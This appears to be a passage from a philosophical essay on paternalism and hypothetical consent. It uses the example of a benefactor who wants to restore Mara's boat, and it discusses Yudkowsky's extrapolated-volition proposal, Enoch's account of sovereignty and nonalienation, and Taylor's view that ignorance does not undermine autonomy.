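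The first part of this reply is stronger than the second. If Mara's neighbours paid for the crew, the village would have restored her boat, but that would be little comfort to Mara. Nearly everyone alive would be in her position, having done nothing to bring about the result. But this matters only for goals that people wanted to reach themselves.

Yudkowsky also expects people to want only limited help. He guesses they would want the AI to give civilisation emergency first aid, but not to do humanity's work for it or decide its future. He lists self-reliance among the things humans treasure, and worries that a careless design might leave out something like it. He mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their liberty.

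### Growing up by proxy

He applied the same restraint to advice. When someone asked what to do if a person disagreed with humanity's extrapolated volition, he answered that the volition would have no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his mind. He guessed that people would be worse off if the AI argued with them or even showed them its reasoning. He thought they should invent their own philosophies, because otherwise they might one day find that they knew no way to answer a question except to ask their volitions.

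This may seem odd, because the proposal depends on simulating the thinking that he wants people to do for themselves. He says the AI would, in principle, approximate the opinion you would hold if it gave you new knowledge, let you think for a year, and watched you grow up for fifty years. If the approximation is good, it isn't immediately clear why anyone should live through the fifty years.

Simulating someone's future judgement would give her only the verdict in advance. Suppose a reliable simulation shows that Mara will decide at eighty that she should have spent more time with her father. She can act on this now, and she may be very glad to know it. But she won't have acquired the judgement that led to it, so she may not be able to draw on it when her neighbour asks her for advice.

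Growing up may also be something that people want to do themselves. The simulation is like Nozick's result machine, except that it delivers a mature opinion instead of a novel. A hedonist would skip the real years if they weren't pleasant. On the achievement view, Mara gains something by working out an opinion of her own life that she doesn't gain by being told it. A preference theorist would ask whether she cared about working it out herself, and the simulation could help answer that, since it might show that the older Mara was glad nobody had told her.

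But not everyone's volition contains a wish to grow. Yudkowsky worries that a literal extrapolation of a six-month-old baby's wishes would lead away from anything like a human adult, because the idea that babies will grow into people belongs to their parents and their genes, not to the babies. He uses this as a reason to start from the wishes of humanity as a whole instead of extrapolating each individual's wishes separately. The example also suggests that the value of growing up can't rest entirely on the wishes of the person growing up, at least at the beginning.

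The simulation must also assume either that the benefactor came or that he didn't. Mara at eighty will have been shaped by fifty years with or without him nearby, and the two possible Maras may disagree about whether he should have come. Arbital's page makes a similar point about civilisations. An AI can't simply predict what people will think in a thousand years and act on that, because its own actions affect what they will think.

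Yudkowsky seems to think that simulated growth should stand in for actual growth only for a time. He expects that once people know enough and are wise enough, their decisions will match their volitions and they can vote directly. He writes that he needs to make his own decisions so that someday he can grow up and vote. If people stopped thinking for themselves because the simulation did it so well, they would never reach that point, and the temporary arrangement would become the permanent one that Atkins feared.

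### Whether "you would have agreed" justifies anything

Even if the benefactor knows exactly what a better-informed Mara would want, the actual Mara hasn't agreed to anything. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) asks whether it can matter that someone who didn't consent would have done so. If an unconscious patient needs blood to survive, it is natural to say that doctors may give it because she would have agreed. Hypothetical consent never requires anything from her, unlike the consent after the fact that Chwang defended.

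Enoch considers two objections to relying on hypothetical consent. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect unless somebody uses it. Similarly, a runner who would have won in other circumstances doesn't get the medal. The second is that hypothetical consent is redundant. If a treatment is permissible because the patient would have consented, and she would have consented because she wants to live, then the treatment seems to be permissible because she wants to live. The doctors could treat her for that reason without appealing to consent.

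Enoch accepts this reasoning for the sake of argument but denies that it makes the consent redundant. A substance might dissolve in water because of any one of several physical structures. If an effect depends on the substance dissolving, saying that it is soluble is a more informative explanation than describing its particular structure, since the other structures would have had the same effect. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, loved life, owed it to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If treating her would be permissible in any of these cases, but not if she would have refused, then the fact that she would have agreed matters, and not just her reasons. Enoch says this shows only that hypothetical consent could matter, not that it does.

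A second patient gives some reason to think it does. She is also unconscious, and survival would be just as good for her, but she is a Christian Scientist with a strong religious commitment against transfusions. Neither woman has consented. Enoch is confident that the two cases differ morally, though he isn't sure whether the difference makes the second transfusion wrong. The difference would be just as clear if each woman owned a half-restored boat, and one had always said she would love help restoring it while the other had sworn never to let a stranger work on it.

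Enoch thinks a claim that begins "she would have agreed if" may be easier to defend when it ends with "she had been conscious" or "she had known about the bridge" than when it ends with "she had been rational". We may have to say what there is good reason to accept before we can say what a rational person would accept. So if the benefactor tells Mara that she would have let the crew in had she been reasonable, he may only be repeating his own case for letting them in.

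Enoch also separates two concerns within autonomy. Roughly, sovereignty is having the say over one's own affairs, and nonalienation is living in keeping with one's deep commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can address the concern about nonalienation but not the one about sovereignty. If the benefactor sends the crew while Mara is unconscious in hospital, he may be correct that she would want it. What happens to her boat then fits with what she cares about, but it still isn't her decision. In March, when she is awake and says no, her hypothetical consent can't give him the authority to go ahead anyway.

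Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, applies the same distinction to actual consent, including the consent of people who have adapted their preferences to poor circumstances. The woman whom nobody helped as a child may be one of them. She exercises her sovereignty when she sends the crew away, but her refusal may not express what she most deeply cares about. A friend could raise that possibility with her without sending in the crew.

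The benefactor might claim that a refusal based on a mistake isn't really Mara's decision, so he isn't overruling her. Taylor rejects the widespread view behind this claim in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, arguing that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy in her decisions. If Taylor is right, Mara's refusal is fully her own even when she wrongly thinks the crew will use plywood. Telling her about the oak may improve her decision, but sending the crew despite her refusal would still override it.

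Yudkowsky reaches much the same conclusion about how people should treat each other, despite what he would let an AI extrapolate. He thinks a helpful human should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because we are bad at working out what other people would want and far too eager to interfere for their benefit. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents with children. He also does not count it as help if a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous and then grants it when Fred tells him to stop talking back. Simply following orders is worse the more a helper is able to do.

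Unlike a genie, the benefactor can tell Mara about the oak, show her the drawings and ask again, and leaving the boat unfinished in the meantime isn't dangerous. If she still says no, he has learned from Mara herself what she wants when she is slightly better informed.
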